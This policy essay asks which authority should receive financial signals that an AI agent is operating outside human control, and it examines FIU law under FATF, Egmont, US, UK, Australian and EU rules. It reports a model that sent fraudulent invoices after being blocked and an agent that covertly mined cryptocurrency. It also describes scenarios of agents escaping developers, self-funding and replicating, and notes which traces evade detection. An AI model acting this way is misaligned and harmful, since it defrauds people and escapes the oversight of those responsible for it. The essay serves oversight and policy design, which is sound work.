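# Which agency should receive and act on financial signals of AI risk

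## What an AI-risk signal in financial data would be, and who could receive it

Banks, payment companies and, in most countries, cryptocurrency exchanges must by law report suspicious transactions to a financial intelligence unit (FIU), the national agency that analyses these reports and passes the results to other authorities. Governments set up FIUs to detect money laundering, the crimes behind it and the funding of terrorism. In the last few years, AI agents have also begun to use accounts. These are programs built on large language models that plan and carry out tasks by themselves, and they can now hold money, pay suppliers and sell services. Some researchers think such an agent could come to support itself with nobody in charge of it. Its payments would pass through the same banks and exchanges that already report to FIUs. But if the agent broke no law, nobody handling its payments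 would have a clear reason to report it, and no agency is clearly responsible for reading such a report.

### How a report travels

The reporting chain starts inside a bank, where monitoring software compares transactions with fixed rules and with the customer's past behaviour. It raises an alert when something does not fit, such as a run of cash deposits just under a reporting threshold or a dormant account that suddenly sends money abroad. An employee reads the customer's file and either closes the alert or passes it to a compliance officer, who decides whether to file a suspicious activity report (called a "suspicious transaction report" in many countries). The officer can file on suspicion without proof. In the United States, the bank normally has 30 days to file and is not allowed to tell the customer.

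The report then enters the FIU's database. In the United States, the FIU is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the Treasury; in the United Kingdom, it is part of the National Crime Agency. Analysts look for other reports on the same person, company or account and compare them with police, tax and company records. Many reports go unused until a later one matches. When analysts find something, they pass it to the police, a prosecutor, the tax office, a security service or a foreign FIU, a step known as dissemination. The recipient then gets court orders, questions people, freezes accounts and brings charges. Many FIUs can briefly delay a payment, but few can do much more on their own.

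Everyone on this route asks whether the money comes from a crime or will fund one. A bank employee who can't think of a crime will usually close the alert without reporting it to the FIU.

### Three ways an AI can turn up in the data

An AI-risk signal is a pattern in financial data suggesting that an AI system is acquiring or spending resources outside effective human control, whether or not anyone suspects a crime. It would be a warning of loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is very hard or impossible. Not every unusual payment by an AI is such a signal, and existing agencies are already responsible for most of what AI does with money.

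Criminal use of AI is the familiar case. A fraud gang that uses an AI agent to write its messages and move its takings between wallets still has victims, proceeds and people to arrest. The AI may make the fraud faster and bigger, but it does not change who should get the report.

An AI can also break the law without anyone asking it to. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a 72-hour test in which seven models each had $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. One of them, Qwen 3.8, sent so much e-mail that its providers blocked it. It then sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it had not done. The company voided the invoices at once. If the strangers had paid, the payment processor would have seen a new account with no trading history receive a burst of income and then a burst of complaints. Invoice fraud looks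 like this whether a person or an AI writes the invoices. A court might struggle to decide who intended to defraud anyone, but an FIU can take the report before that is settled, and the police can visit the named account holder.

The remaining case is an AI that earns its money lawfully while nobody controls it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels by which an agent might reach that point. At Level 1, a human sponsor supplies the accounts and computing, and can stop the agent by withdrawing either. Level 2 begins when the agent breaks even (E[R] ≥ C), meaning that its expected revenue over some period at least covers the cost of running the model, buying tools and server space, paying transaction fees and redoing failed work. Such an agent funds itself but still depends on one host, who can switch it off. At Level 3, it can copy itself to new servers,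 and it persists as long as new copies start faster than anyone takes old ones down. A Level 4 agent also rewrites its own code and strategy as conditions change.

An AI agent could end up funding its own operation without anyone intending it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), an openly speculative paper, considers agents whose owners die. The agent goes on trading and selling analysis, collects the income in its own wallet, and spends it on the computing that keeps it running. If it holds its cryptographic keys inside sealed hardware, even the person who launched it cannot take them back.

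The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a wallet automates an agent without making it autonomous, because whoever runs the servers can still shut them down. The important question is therefore whether there is a person who would notice trouble and could stop it, and a payment record does not show that. Even the scales that researchers use for financial autonomy assume there is such a person. The scale in *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs from an agent that only gives advice to one that manages a portfolio with no human approving individual transactions, and a human still sets the goals at the highest level.

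### A hypothetical company

A software company in country A is registered, files its accounts and pays its taxes. Its director is a real person who signs the required documents but makes no decisions. An AI agent writes the software, sells it, answers customers and pays the bills. Sales bring in $40,000 a month. The agent spends $34,000 of that, or 85 per cent, on computing from providers in country B, and sends whatever remains after tax and fees to a cryptocurrency exchange in country C as a reserve. No customers complain. Nobody, including the director, follows what the agent is doing or would know how to stop it.

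The agent needs the company because it cannot get a bank account by itself. Gong (2026) explains in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that a software agent in conventional finance has to get through account opening, identity checks and money-laundering screening, whereas anyone or anything can control a cryptocurrency wallet. A company director in name only gets the agent past these checks. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets international standards against money laundering, tells banks to look for the person who ultimately owns or controls a company. If a bank finds no such person, it may record the senior manager instead, so the form would still have a name on it.

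This is also the only point where existing rules are relevant to the company. A bank that learned the director was a front might well file a report for that reason alone. But the report would be about a suspected nominee director, and the police or tax officer who read it would find a firm that owes nothing and has cheated nobody.

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of the traces an uncontrolled AI would leave, estimates that a highly active agent costs around $75 a day, for upwards of five million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) of output. At that price, $34,000 a month would let the company keep about fifteen such agents running continuously. In Qu and colleagues' scheme, the company has passed break-even and is at Level 2. If the agent can restart itself with a second provider when the first cuts it off, it is approaching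 Level 3.

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) provides one argument that an authority should care about the company. Money makes almost any goal easier to reach, so a system with the wrong goals would tend to seek money whatever those goals were. Money also buys the computing that a system needs to copy itself. By the time such a system did visible harm, it could be much harder to stop. The argument against is that the company has harmed no one, and its customers got their software. A state that watches lawful small firms because of what their software might do later has gone well beyond catching criminals, and most of the firms it watched would be what they appear to be. Both arguments have force, and the company is a useful test because there is no crime or victim to settle the matter.

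### How close agents are to this

Nobody has documented an agent in the company's position, but agents with real accounts are now easy to find. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the research group Andon Labs that began on 30 November 2026. Three of the strongest models each ran five businesses, and each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card and card processing through Stripe. The rules barred human help. All fifteen businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89 per business, and sold nothing. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an earlier trial in which a model ran a live phone app for 24 hours with a checking account and a virtual Visa card. The app gained five users and no new revenue.

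These results count against the idea that an agent can start from nothing and soon reach $40,000 a month. They are weaker evidence about longer periods, since few human founders turn a profit in three days either. Taking over a business that already has customers may be easier. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an AI system now runs three firms that its maker bought. Monthly revenue at one has grown by 127.7 per cent, while revenue at another is still 3 per cent below its level at purchase. These figures don't show whether the firms are profitable, and Skyfall AI is still responsible for all three. Still, if a company like the one in country A ever exists, it may well begin as an ordinary business whose owner handed the work to an AI system and then died, sold up or lost interest.

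Agents also pay each other and buy services directly, mostly in stablecoins, which are digital tokens that issuers try to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. They use stablecoins because card processors charge a fixed fee on each payment, and *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) points out that a flat 30-cent fee takes nearly all of a 31-cent payment. In x402, the most widely deployed system for such purchases, a website responds to a request with a price, and the agent signs a stablecoin payment to get what it requested.

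*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments on one blockchain, Base, in the 280 days to 23 June 2026. They were worth $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. About 85 per cent of the payments moved between wallets in the same linked cluster, and some of those wallets were paying themselves. The researchers could confirm only $187,861 in payments to services they could name, though as much as $20.3 million might have been genuine. The hypothetical company would take in about $370,000 over the same number of days, nearly twice the confirmed amount.

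An agency that took registration figures at face value would also badly overestimate how many agents are earning money. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied a public register on which agents can claim an identity. By May 2026 it held more than 170,000 entries across three blockchains, but only 3 to 15 per cent, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file and at least one working service.

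Companies and legislators are working on ways to control AI agents. Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, has added settings that give customers more say over how their agents trade, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026). PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026) describes how members of Congress considered who sent an agent and who answers for it when it moves money. Both efforts assume that somebody sent the agent and still wants to be in charge, but in country A there is only the director.

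### What the traces would give away

Bollinger and colleagues did their study through the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact and published it in June 2026. Over twelve weeks they reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 specialists in AI security, open-source investigation, cyber defence and neighbouring fields. They worked from two scenarios. In one, an agent escapes its developer and gathers computing power, money and other resources. In the other, an institution gives an agent legitimate access to its systems and the agent drifts from what its operators want. They listed twelve observable traces and rated each for how feasible it is to detect and how informative it would be to an analyst.

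None of the twelve kinds of trace that Bollinger and colleagues rate is a bank or payment record. The closest is a group of procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings, which belongs to the scenario of the drifting institution. The traces they put first are conversations that users have published in which an AI misbehaves, far more output than a task required, and network traffic to the few companies that run the most capable models. They do include financial intelligence as a complementary layer, and suggest looking for billing anomalies, purchases of computing and cryptocurrency flows. They also say that the financial trace of autonomous agents still needs separate research. All of their ratings are working judgements, because there has been no confirmed loss-of-control incident to check them against.

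Bank data may not be enough to identify AI agents. An agent may not pay for its computing at all; it could break into other people's machines or misuse capacity that somebody has already paid for. Marino and Juels cite a similar, small-scale case in which an agent under development at Alibaba opened hidden network connections and began mining cryptocurrency without any instruction to do so, which no bank would have seen. One interviewee in the Arcadia study thought it futile to look for technical differences between agents and people, since both use the same devices and channels. Another, a security engineer, said of years of trying to flag unusual server and browser activity automatically, "we never really succeeded at that". The comparison with banks is not exact, since they hold identity files and long account histories that the engineer did not have, but their monitoring software also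 looks for unusual behaviour.

The company's bank in country A sees income from card sales, large regular payments to foreign cloud providers, tax, and a monthly transfer to an exchange. A one-person start-up that sells an AI product could show almost the same statement. Activity at all hours would not distinguish the two, and the Arcadia study rates that trace low because it is so easy to mimic. The exchange in country C holds an identity file that names the same director.

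Blockchain analysis has a further difficulty, which Ling and colleagues explain. Investigators usually identify fake trading by its automation, its identical amounts and its many wallets funded from a single source, but honest agents' trading has all of these features too. The only test that still works is whether money leaves the wallets under common control and reaches an outsider. This test detects sham business, so it would not flag the company in country A, which pays real suppliers for real computing.

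Perhaps the better clue is that the company pays no wages, rent or dividends, and that none of its money ends up with a person, apart from some fee to its director. An analyst could check for this with a year of statements. It is unknown whether the check would pick out uncontrolled agents or mostly frugal founders who reinvest everything, and none of the Arcadia study's twelve traces is of this kind.

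The computing provider in country B is better placed than the bank or the exchange. It receives most of the company's money, may be able to see what runs on its machines, and can turn them off. But cloud companies generally have no duty to report to an FIU.

### Who could receive the signal

There are four candidates. Most people in finance would first think of the FIU, with a wider remit, because the reports already go there. A national-security service has investigative powers and is used to acting on weak evidence, but a tax-paying software firm is an unusual target for it. An AI safety institute (a government body that tests and studies advanced AI models) or an AI regulator would be more likely to understand what the agent is doing, but would not normally see anyone's bank records. The fourth is a new body or a joint unit that draws staff and data from several agencies. The Arcadia study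 leans towards a new body, but as an international monitor that would not read bank reports.

The same five tests apply to each of them.

| Test | What it asks in the case of the company |
|---|---|
| Authority to receive | Does the law allow the agency to take a bank's report on a customer whom nobody suspects of a crime? |
| Ability to interpret | Could its staff tell the company from a small start-up with heavy computing bills? |
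| Power to act | Could it question the director, hold a payment or have the computing switched off, or does it know an agency that could? |
| Reach abroad | Could it get the provider's records from country B and the exchange's from country C, and would it have permission to use them for this purpose? |
| Safeguards against misuse | What would stop it from turning data on lawful firms to other ends? |

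The safeguards matter because of mission creep, the gradual use of powers or data for purposes beyond those lawmakers approved. A signal that doesn't depend on a crime is easy to stretch to other purposes. Strength on one test also does not make up for weakness on another. An agency in country A might receive the bank's report, read it correctly and have every domestic power it needs, but the AI agent would keep operating if nobody in country B were willing to turn off the servers.

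## What the law lets a financial intelligence unit collect and pass on

An FIU can collect and pass on only what its own country's law allows. Those laws vary, but most follow an international text, Recommendation 29 of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). The Egmont Group (2025), the international association of FIUs, repeats that text in its Charter, which binds its members. A parliament that wanted its FIU to handle AI-risk signals would first have to check whether these international rules allow that, and then identify which parts of its own statutes need changing.

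### Recommendation 29, function by function

CFATF's *Recommendation 29*, a reprint by the FATF's Caribbean affiliate, defines a financial intelligence unit (FIU) as a national centre that receives and analyses suspicious transaction reports and "other information relevant to money laundering, associated predicate offences and terrorist financing", and passes on the results. Predicate offences are the crimes that produced the laundered money, such as fraud or drug trafficking.

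The standard's wording is loosest on what an FIU can receive. "At a minimum", an FIU should get suspicious transaction reports, along with "other information as required by national legislation". The note's examples of this other information are reports of cash payments and wire transfers, which banks in many countries file whenever an amount passes a threshold, so the standard already accepts reports that aren't based on suspicion. On this wording, country A could require its banks to report every company that spends most of its income on computing and pays no wages, and its FIU could receive those reports. Someone could fairly object that the phrase covers only information used to find money laundering, since all of the note's examples are of that kind.

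Analysis is more closely tied to crime. In operational analysis, staff follow particular people, accounts and payments to look for links to the proceeds of crime, money laundering, predicate offences or terrorist financing. An analyst who followed the hypothetical company's money would reach the cloud providers in country B and the exchange in country C without finding any such link. Strategic analysis, the study of trends and patterns, is slightly less restricted. A fraud gang could also use AI-run companies, so an FIU with a real interest in the laundering could study them as a laundering risk and describe to banks what they look like, without needing new powers.

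Dissemination is the main obstacle. Under the note, an FIU should be able to pass information to other authorities on its own initiative "when there are grounds to suspect" money laundering, a predicate offence or terrorist financing. It should also be able to answer requests made under Recommendation 31, which covers the powers of police and others who investigate those crimes. An AI safety institute does not investigate them, so an FIU could lawfully add the company's file to its database and then have no one to send it to.

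The FIU has very wide access to data. It should be able to ask the bank for more information and to use financial, administrative and police records, public sources and sometimes commercial databases. But these powers exist so that the unit can do its analysis properly, and an analyst who isn't looking into a possible crime would have trouble justifying their use.

The note also requires that the FIU decide independently what to analyse, request and disseminate. A parliament writing an AI remit could therefore allow the FIU to forward AI-risk reports to an AI institute, but a law that made it forward every report would take that decision away from it. States do not apply the principle very strictly, though. The Congressional Research Service's *The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN)* (2026) describes American law enforcement agencies as having access to the intelligence that FinCEN,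 the US unit, collects.

### Whether a legislature may go further

Recommendation 29 is better read as setting a minimum. It mostly describes what an FIU "should be able to" do, and it doesn't forbid anything else. The note explains the "core mandate" of an FIU, which implies that a unit can have duties outside the core. It also lets countries choose their own model of FIU. More generally, the FATF (2012) says countries should implement its standards "through measures adapted to their particular circumstances".

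FinCEN and AUSTRAC, the Australian unit, both write and enforce rules for banks, a role that Recommendation 29 does not mention. The recommendation also does not mention proliferation financing (paying for weapons of mass destruction), but Australian regulations on it took effect on 31 March 2026, according to Bright Law's *AML/CTF April 2026 final consolidated Act and Rules update* (2026).

The sentence on spontaneous dissemination describes a power that every country must give its FIU, and a country can meet that requirement and still grant a further power. A reasonable objection to this reading is that the drafters would have had no reason to mention grounds for suspicion if FIUs could send anything to anyone. Banks also hand over information about their customers without a warrant or the customer's knowledge, and the usual justification is that it goes to people who are pursuing crime.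 These are good reasons for caution about a wider remit, but weaker reasons to read the sentence as a limit.

The FATF last amended its standards in June 2026, but its published list of amendments runs only to February 2025. That list contains no amendments to Recommendation 29, so a legislature should not expect the FATF to have settled the point. The note requires that the FIU have enough money, staff and technology to carry out its mandate effectively. An assessor could therefore mark a country down if the new work weakened the FIU's existing work, for example if analysts were busy with software companies while money laundering cases waited.

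### The Egmont Charter and its requirement 11

The Egmont Group's members revised its Charter in November 2025. To be eligible for membership, a unit must meet the FATF definition, be fully operational, and be willing and legally able to exchange information with its counterparts. An FIU with an extra task would still be the national centre for suspicious transaction reports, so it should still meet the definition. The difficulty is a new appendix, as binding as the rest of the Charter, that sets 18 requirements for an independent FIU.

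Under requirement 11, "FIU staff are not subject to assignments outside an FIU's core mandate." The explanation beneath it is slightly looser, and rules out work that does not directly relate to the core mandate "or AML/CFT activities more broadly". (AML/CFT stands for anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism.)

Read literally, this excludes AI-risk work. The FATF note uses "core mandate" to mean the functions in Recommendation 29, and the extra words show how far beyond those functions staff may go. The heads of the FIUs would not have needed to add those words if any duty that a parliament wrote into law became part of the core mandate.

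But the requirement can also be read as a rule about who gives the FIU its orders, because it sits among other rules of that type. A parent agency may not reassign FIU staff without the explicit authorisation of the FIU's head, outsiders should not impose staff on the unit, and the head should do the hiring. These rules are all meant to stop a minister or police chief from borrowing analysts for unrelated work. Requirement 14 supports this reading, since it holds an FIU to "the mandate it is given in legislation", which implies that parliaments decide the mandate. On this reading, a statute that gave the FIU an AI task, with its own budget and under the head's control, would comply. A minister's instruction to start looking at AI companies would not. Nor would an FIU's own decision to start collecting reports on them without a legal basis, because requirement 14 also bars a unit from acting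 beyond its powers.

The second reading fits the purpose of the appendix better, but the literal wording is strong enough that a government would be unwise to legislate without asking the Egmont secretariat. It would have to notify the secretariat anyway, because members must report significant changes to their structure, mandate or operational status that "may affect" their eligibility, which is a low threshold. A government could also avoid the problem by leaving the AI work to another body's staff, so that FIU analysts only receive the reports and pass them on.

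There is time to find out, because existing members have until 30 November 2028 to implement the revised provisions. Until then, they face no compliance review or sanctions over those provisions as long as they can show they are making an effort. The group's committee can extend the period for a member with a good reason. The heads of the FIUs can also amend the Charter by consensus, and the chair can stop a single member from blocking an agreement once the chair considers that member's objection dealt with. The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority must issue guidelines on the same subject, FIU independence, by 10 July 2028, according to Lawplayer's *Directive (EU) 2024/1640* (2024).

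The Charter allows members that do not comply to be suspended or expelled. If country A's unit were outside the group, it would lose the secure channel through which it asks foreign FIUs for records, and it needs that channel to learn anything from countries B and C.

### United States

Section 310 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code sets out the powers of FinCEN's director, including broad access to data. The director runs a government-wide data service that covers bank reports, other agencies' records and "other privately and publicly available information".

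The limit is on use. The director may analyse and disseminate data for seven purposes:

- pointing law enforcement agencies to possible crimes
- supporting criminal investigations and related proceedings, including tax and forfeiture cases
- telling regulators about breaches of the reporting rules
- evaluating special currency reporting requirements
- identifying new trends in money laundering and other financial crime
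- supporting intelligence work that protects against terrorism
- supporting government initiatives against money laundering

A file on the company would serve none of these. Even the purpose that mentions intelligence work has terrorism attached to it.

The purpose clause of the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American reporting law, is looser. The clause, section 5311 of the same *Title 31—Money and Finance*, covers reports that are highly useful in "criminal, tax, or regulatory investigations, risk assessments, or proceedings". It does not limit "regulatory" to finance. If Congress created an AI regulator with investigative powers, that regulator could argue that the clause includes its work.

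Congress rewrote this clause in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, and one stated aim of that Act was to adapt the system to "new and emerging threats". The change is narrower than that aim might suggest. According to the Congressional Research Service, it added the prevention of harm to the financial system and national security from illicit financial activity, and nothing the company does with its money is illicit. The service also quotes a speech by Him Das, then FinCEN's acting director, about what lawmakers failed to foresee after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Das mentioned artificial intelligence as a tool that could help officials recognise crimes, rather than as a threat.

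A purpose clause does not require banks to file reports. Section 5318(g) lets the Treasury require reports of suspicious transactions relevant to a possible violation of law or regulation. The Treasury's rules also cover payments that have no apparent lawful purpose or are out of character for the customer, if the bank knows of no reasonable explanation. A software company's cloud bill has an obvious explanation, so it would not meet that test.

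Congress would therefore have to widen section 5318(g) and add an eighth purpose to section 310. FinCEN could not expand its authority on its own. It lists "other delegated regulatory responsibilities" among its powers, but the Treasury can delegate only the powers Congress has given it.

### United Kingdom

The UK FIU, inside the National Crime Agency (NCA), has no separate statute. Banks report to it mainly under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, which requires a report when they know or suspect, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone is laundering money. Money laundering means dealing with property that represents a benefit from criminal conduct. The Terrorism Act 2000 contains a similar duty for terrorist funds. Neither duty covers income from selling working software to satisfied customers.

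The Crime and Courts Act 2013 determines what the NCA may do with information. The agency's intelligence function covers information relevant to fighting organised crime, serious crime and any other kind of crime, which is broad but still doesn't cover the company. The Act also lets anyone disclose information to the agency for the purposes of its functions, and lets its officers pass information on for those purposes. With one amendment, Parliament could give the NCA a function concerning uncontrolled AI systems. Banks could then report voluntarily, and officers could pass on the information for that purpose. To make banks report, Parliament would also have to change the 2002 Act or write a separate duty.

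The drawback is that a function given to the NCA belongs to the whole agency, including its criminal investigators. Under the Egmont requirements, an FIU must protect its data from its parent agency, so the amendment would have to state who inside the NCA could see the reports.

### Australia

Australian law comes closest to covering the company already. Under section 41 of the Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Act 2006, a bank must report suspicions of tax evasion and of various crimes. It must also report if it suspects that a customer, or an agent dealing with the bank for the customer, is not who they claim to be. Parliament wrote this second requirement with impostors in mind, and an AI agent that logs in to the company's account as its director and answers the bank's messages in the director's name is arguably an impostor. But it is unclear whether software can be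 an "agent" under the Act, and if the director agreed to the arrangement, the claim of identity might be true enough to fall outside the requirement.

The Act also allows for reports that involve no suspicion. Section 46A covers transfers involving unverified "self-hosted" wallets, which are cryptocurrency wallets that the user controls directly rather than through an exchange (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026). The company keeps its reserve at an exchange, so its transfers there would not trigger this duty, but the section is a model for a reporting rule based on a feature of the payment rather than a suspected crime.

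Passing the report on would be easier than in the United States, because AUSTRAC's chief executive can authorise officials of other government agencies to see its information for their agencies' own functions. If an AI safety body were part of a government department, its access would depend on whether reading such reports was one of the department's functions. A cautious drafter would still amend section 41 to add a ground for reporting, since a bank that doesn't notice the impersonation has nothing to report.

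Australia may also let AUSTRAC do more than pass on reports. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *2026 Reforms to the Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Act 2006* (2026) describes a bill, introduced on 12 March 2026, that would let AUSTRAC's chief executive restrict or prohibit high-risk products, services or delivery channels. Such an order would apply to a whole type of account rather than to one company.

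### European Union

In the EU, one law governs what banks report and another governs what FIUs do with those reports. Article 69 of Regulation 2024/1624 requires a bank to report when it knows, suspects or has reasonable grounds to suspect that funds or activities are the proceeds of criminal activity, or are related to terrorist financing or criminal activity. This duty covers more than money laundering, but it applies only where there is a known or suspected link to crime. Article 74 requires sellers to report, even without any suspicion of crime, any car sold for private use at €250,000 or more and any private boat or aircraft sold at €7.5 million or more.

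EU Directive 2024/1640 follows Recommendation 29 closely. An FIU receives banks' reports and any other information relevant to money laundering, its predicate offences or terrorist financing. It is responsible for passing on its results "where there are grounds to suspect" one of these crimes. The preamble describes the recipients as authorities with an investigative, prosecutorial or judicial role, and others with a dedicated role in fighting the same crimes.

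An AI regulator would need a place on that list. Transparency International EU's *FIUs EU institutional framework* (2026) explains that the legal label "competent authority" brings the powers and data access that the rules grant to such authorities. Simply adding an AI regulator to the category could therefore give it far more than the occasional report about an AI-run company. A narrow provision covering only those reports would be safer.

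A national parliament cannot rewrite Article 69, because an EU regulation applies directly. It has more freedom with the directive, which each country must turn into national law. EU Monitor (2024) lists deadlines between July 2025 and July 2029, with most provisions due by 10 July 2027, so many parliaments have had their FIU laws open for amendment anyway. The directive does not forbid an FIU to have other tasks, and it lets countries give their units access to more data than it requires. But EU data protection law restricts the reuse of personal data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. It would be cleaner for EU lawmakers to amend Article 69 of the regulation and Article 19 of the directive.

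Changing the reporting form would not be enough. Regulation Tomorrow's *AMLA consults on draft ITS on the format for reporting suspicions* (2026) describes a consultation, opened on 2 July 2026, on a common EU format for these reports. Adding a box for suspected AI involvement to that format would help analysts find AI-driven fraud among the reports they already get, but a bank would fill it in only after suspecting a crime.

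| Law | What makes a bank report | What the unit may pass on | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A possible violation of law, or a payment with no apparent lawful purpose or reasonable explanation | Data that serves one of seven purposes, most of them about crime or terrorism | Section 5318(g) and the list of purposes in section 310 |
| United Kingdom | Suspected money laundering or terrorist financing | Information for the NCA's functions and other permitted purposes | The NCA's functions in the 2013 Act, and a new duty if reports are to be compulsory |
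| Australia | A suspected crime, tax evasion or false identity | Information that other agencies need for their own functions | Section 41, unless "false identity" covers software that poses as the director |
| European Union | Suspected criminal activity or terrorist financing | Results that give grounds to suspect those crimes | Article 69 of the regulation, Article 19 of the directive and the range of recipients |

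### The company's file under EU rules

Suppose country A is in the EU and the new rules already apply. During a routine review, the bank asks the company's director how the business works, and the director cannot explain it. Article 69 of the regulation also covers "suspicions arising from the inability to conduct customer due diligence" (due diligence means checking who the customer is and what it does), so the bank files a report. Article 72 protects the bank from liability for reporting in good faith, even if no crime took place.

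An analyst at the FIU can find out much more than the bank could. Article 21 of the directive gives the unit access to tax data, social security registers, company accounts and registers of beneficial owners. The unit can also demand records from any firm the rules cover, even if nobody has filed a report. The analyst could soon establish that the company employs nobody and pays no dividends. An American analyst would have less information because in March 2025 FinCEN stopped requiring domestic companies to report their beneficial owners, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

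The FIU has no grounds to suspect money laundering, so Article 19 gives it no basis for sending the file to anyone. It also cannot use its powers to suspend a payment (for up to 10 working days in most countries) or an account (for up to five), because both require a suspicion of money laundering or terrorist financing. It can make a bank monitor an account only if the customer presents a significant risk of those crimes or their predicate offences. It may warn the bank's supervisor about general trends, but without naming the company. If an AI safety institute heard of the case and asked for the file, the FIU would have no duty to answer, since such requests must also be based on a concern about these crimes. The directive also requires every FIU to appoint a Fundamental Rights Officer to advise it, and that officer might well question whether the analyst should still be reading a law-abiding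 firm's tax records.

The financial intelligence unit might be able to pass on the file if country A punishes false entries in its company register. The police would then receive a case about a director who does not actually run the company, with the AI system as background.

If a bank reported a company only because an AI system seemed to be running it, and suspected no crime, the report would fall outside Article 69 and the bank could not count on the protection of Article 72. It would be in a worse position than a bank that mistakenly suspected a crime. Any new reporting duty would have to extend that protection to such reports, or banks' lawyers would advise against making them.

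These reporting rules do not cover cloud providers. Article 3 of the directive lets a country extend the rules to other sectors, but only if they are exposed to money laundering or terrorist financing, so a government could not add cloud companies merely because uncontrolled AI systems rent their machines. The government must also justify any extension to the European Commission and normally wait six months.

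A legislature could instead create a new crime and leave the reporting laws unchanged. If country A made it an offence to operate an AI system that nobody is able to stop, or to act as a company director on its behalf, the company's income might count as the proceeds of crime. The bank would then have to report its suspicion, and the FIU could send the file to the police. Neither Recommendation 29 nor the Egmont Charter would prevent this. On paper this is probably the shortest route, but somebody has to commit the offence, and an owner who dies and leaves an agent trading has hardly done so. The director might not know enough to be guilty, and the bank would still have to notice that nobody was in charge.

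## Sharing reports with foreign units under the Egmont rules

Suppose country A has changed its laws so that its FIU can take the bank's report on the AI-run company and pass it to an AI safety institute. The analyst still has to ask the FIU in country B for help getting the cloud provider's records, and the FIU in country C for help getting the exchange's. The Egmont Group's *Principles for Information Exchange Between Financial Intelligence Units* (2025) set the rules for such requests and bind members just as the Charter does. The heads of the member units approved the principles in 2013 and last revised them in July 2025.

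Under the Egmont rules, FIUs must be able to help each other against money laundering and terrorist financing, and they may help with other matters if their own law allows it. People often overlook the second part and say that FIUs may share information only about those two crimes. The broader permission helps the company less than one might hope, because it depends on the laws of countries B and C.

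### What one unit owes another

The analyst in country A sends the request over the Egmont Secure Web, the group's network. Under Principle 20, the request should describe the case, explain its link to the country receiving it and ask for no more than the case needs. Under Principle 24, it should also give the reason for asking and, as far as possible, how the analyst will use the answer. Here the reason is that a company seems to have no one in charge of it, although nobody suspects a crime.

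Principle 12 calls for an adequate legal basis for cooperation on money laundering, its predicate offences and terrorist financing. Under Principle 13, units should offer each other the widest range of help against the same crimes, whether or not they are asked, on a reciprocal basis. A country can meet both principles even if its FIU can cooperate only on these crimes. Principle 30 gives examples of bad reasons for refusing a request, such as that it involves tax, that banks owe their customers secrecy, or that the requesting unit is a different kind of agency. The absence of a suspected crime is not among the examples, and Country C could refuse for that reason as long as it explained the refusal.

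FIUs have the power to exchange more information than they have a duty to exchange. Principle 27 covers everything that the FATF standards require an FIU to be able to get and, in part (b), "any other information which they have the power to obtain or access" domestically, subject to reciprocity. The same words appear in the interpretive note to CFATF's *Recommendation 40*, the FATF standard on cooperation between agencies without going through the courts. Part (b) would seem to have no purpose if the rules confined sharing to what the fight against money laundering requires.

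However, part (b) may only be about kinds of records, such as a land register that the FATF does not require FIUs to search, and it names no new purpose for searching them. The Egmont glossary also defines "financial intelligence" as analysed information about transactions with a suspected link to money laundering, its predicate offences or terrorist financing. But Principle 27 uses the word "information", which the glossary defines separately as raw data or facts from various sources, with no mention of crime. The better reading is that part (b) neither adds AI risk to the purposes of exchange nor rules it out.

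The words about domestic power matter more in practice. If country C's law lets its FIU demand a customer's file only when looking for money laundering, the unit cannot obtain the file for an AI inquiry and so has nothing to exchange under part (b). Principle 18, on searches that one unit runs for another, has the same limit. Under it, units should hand over whatever they could have obtained in a domestic case. Since July 2025, it has also explicitly allowed either unit to restrict such a search.

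### Permission to use the answer

Article 3.1 of the Egmont Group's Charter lets financial intelligence units (FIUs) exchange information freely for analysis within the units, but forbids a unit to pass it on or use it for anything else without the consent of the unit that provided it. Principle 38, which is more detailed, lets a unit use information only for the purpose for which it was requested or sent, and requires prior authorisation for anything further.

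This restriction can apply to records the analyst already has. Suppose the company's director also fronts for another firm, and country C sent over the director's exchange file two years ago for a tax fraud case. The analyst could answer several questions with the file, which is in country A's database, but cannot use it for the AI inquiry until country C agrees.

Under Principle 32, units should grant consent promptly and to the largest extent possible, but they may refuse on certain grounds. One is that passing the information on would fall "beyond the scope of application of its AML/CFT provisions", where "its" refers to the unit giving the information. Country A's new AI law therefore doesn't help, because country C assesses the request under its own anti-money-laundering law. Another ground is that disclosure would be clearly disproportionate to the legitimate interests of a person or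 company, and the company could make a fairly strong argument for this. Both grounds permit refusal but don't require it, so country C could still consent.

An FIU's grounds for refusing could depend on which law contains its AI mandate. If country C's parliament put the mandate in its anti-money-laundering act, AI-risk reports would arguably fall within the scope of that act's provisions, and the FIU would lose the first ground for refusing. If parliament put the mandate in a separate AI act, the FIU would keep that ground, even if its powers were identical.

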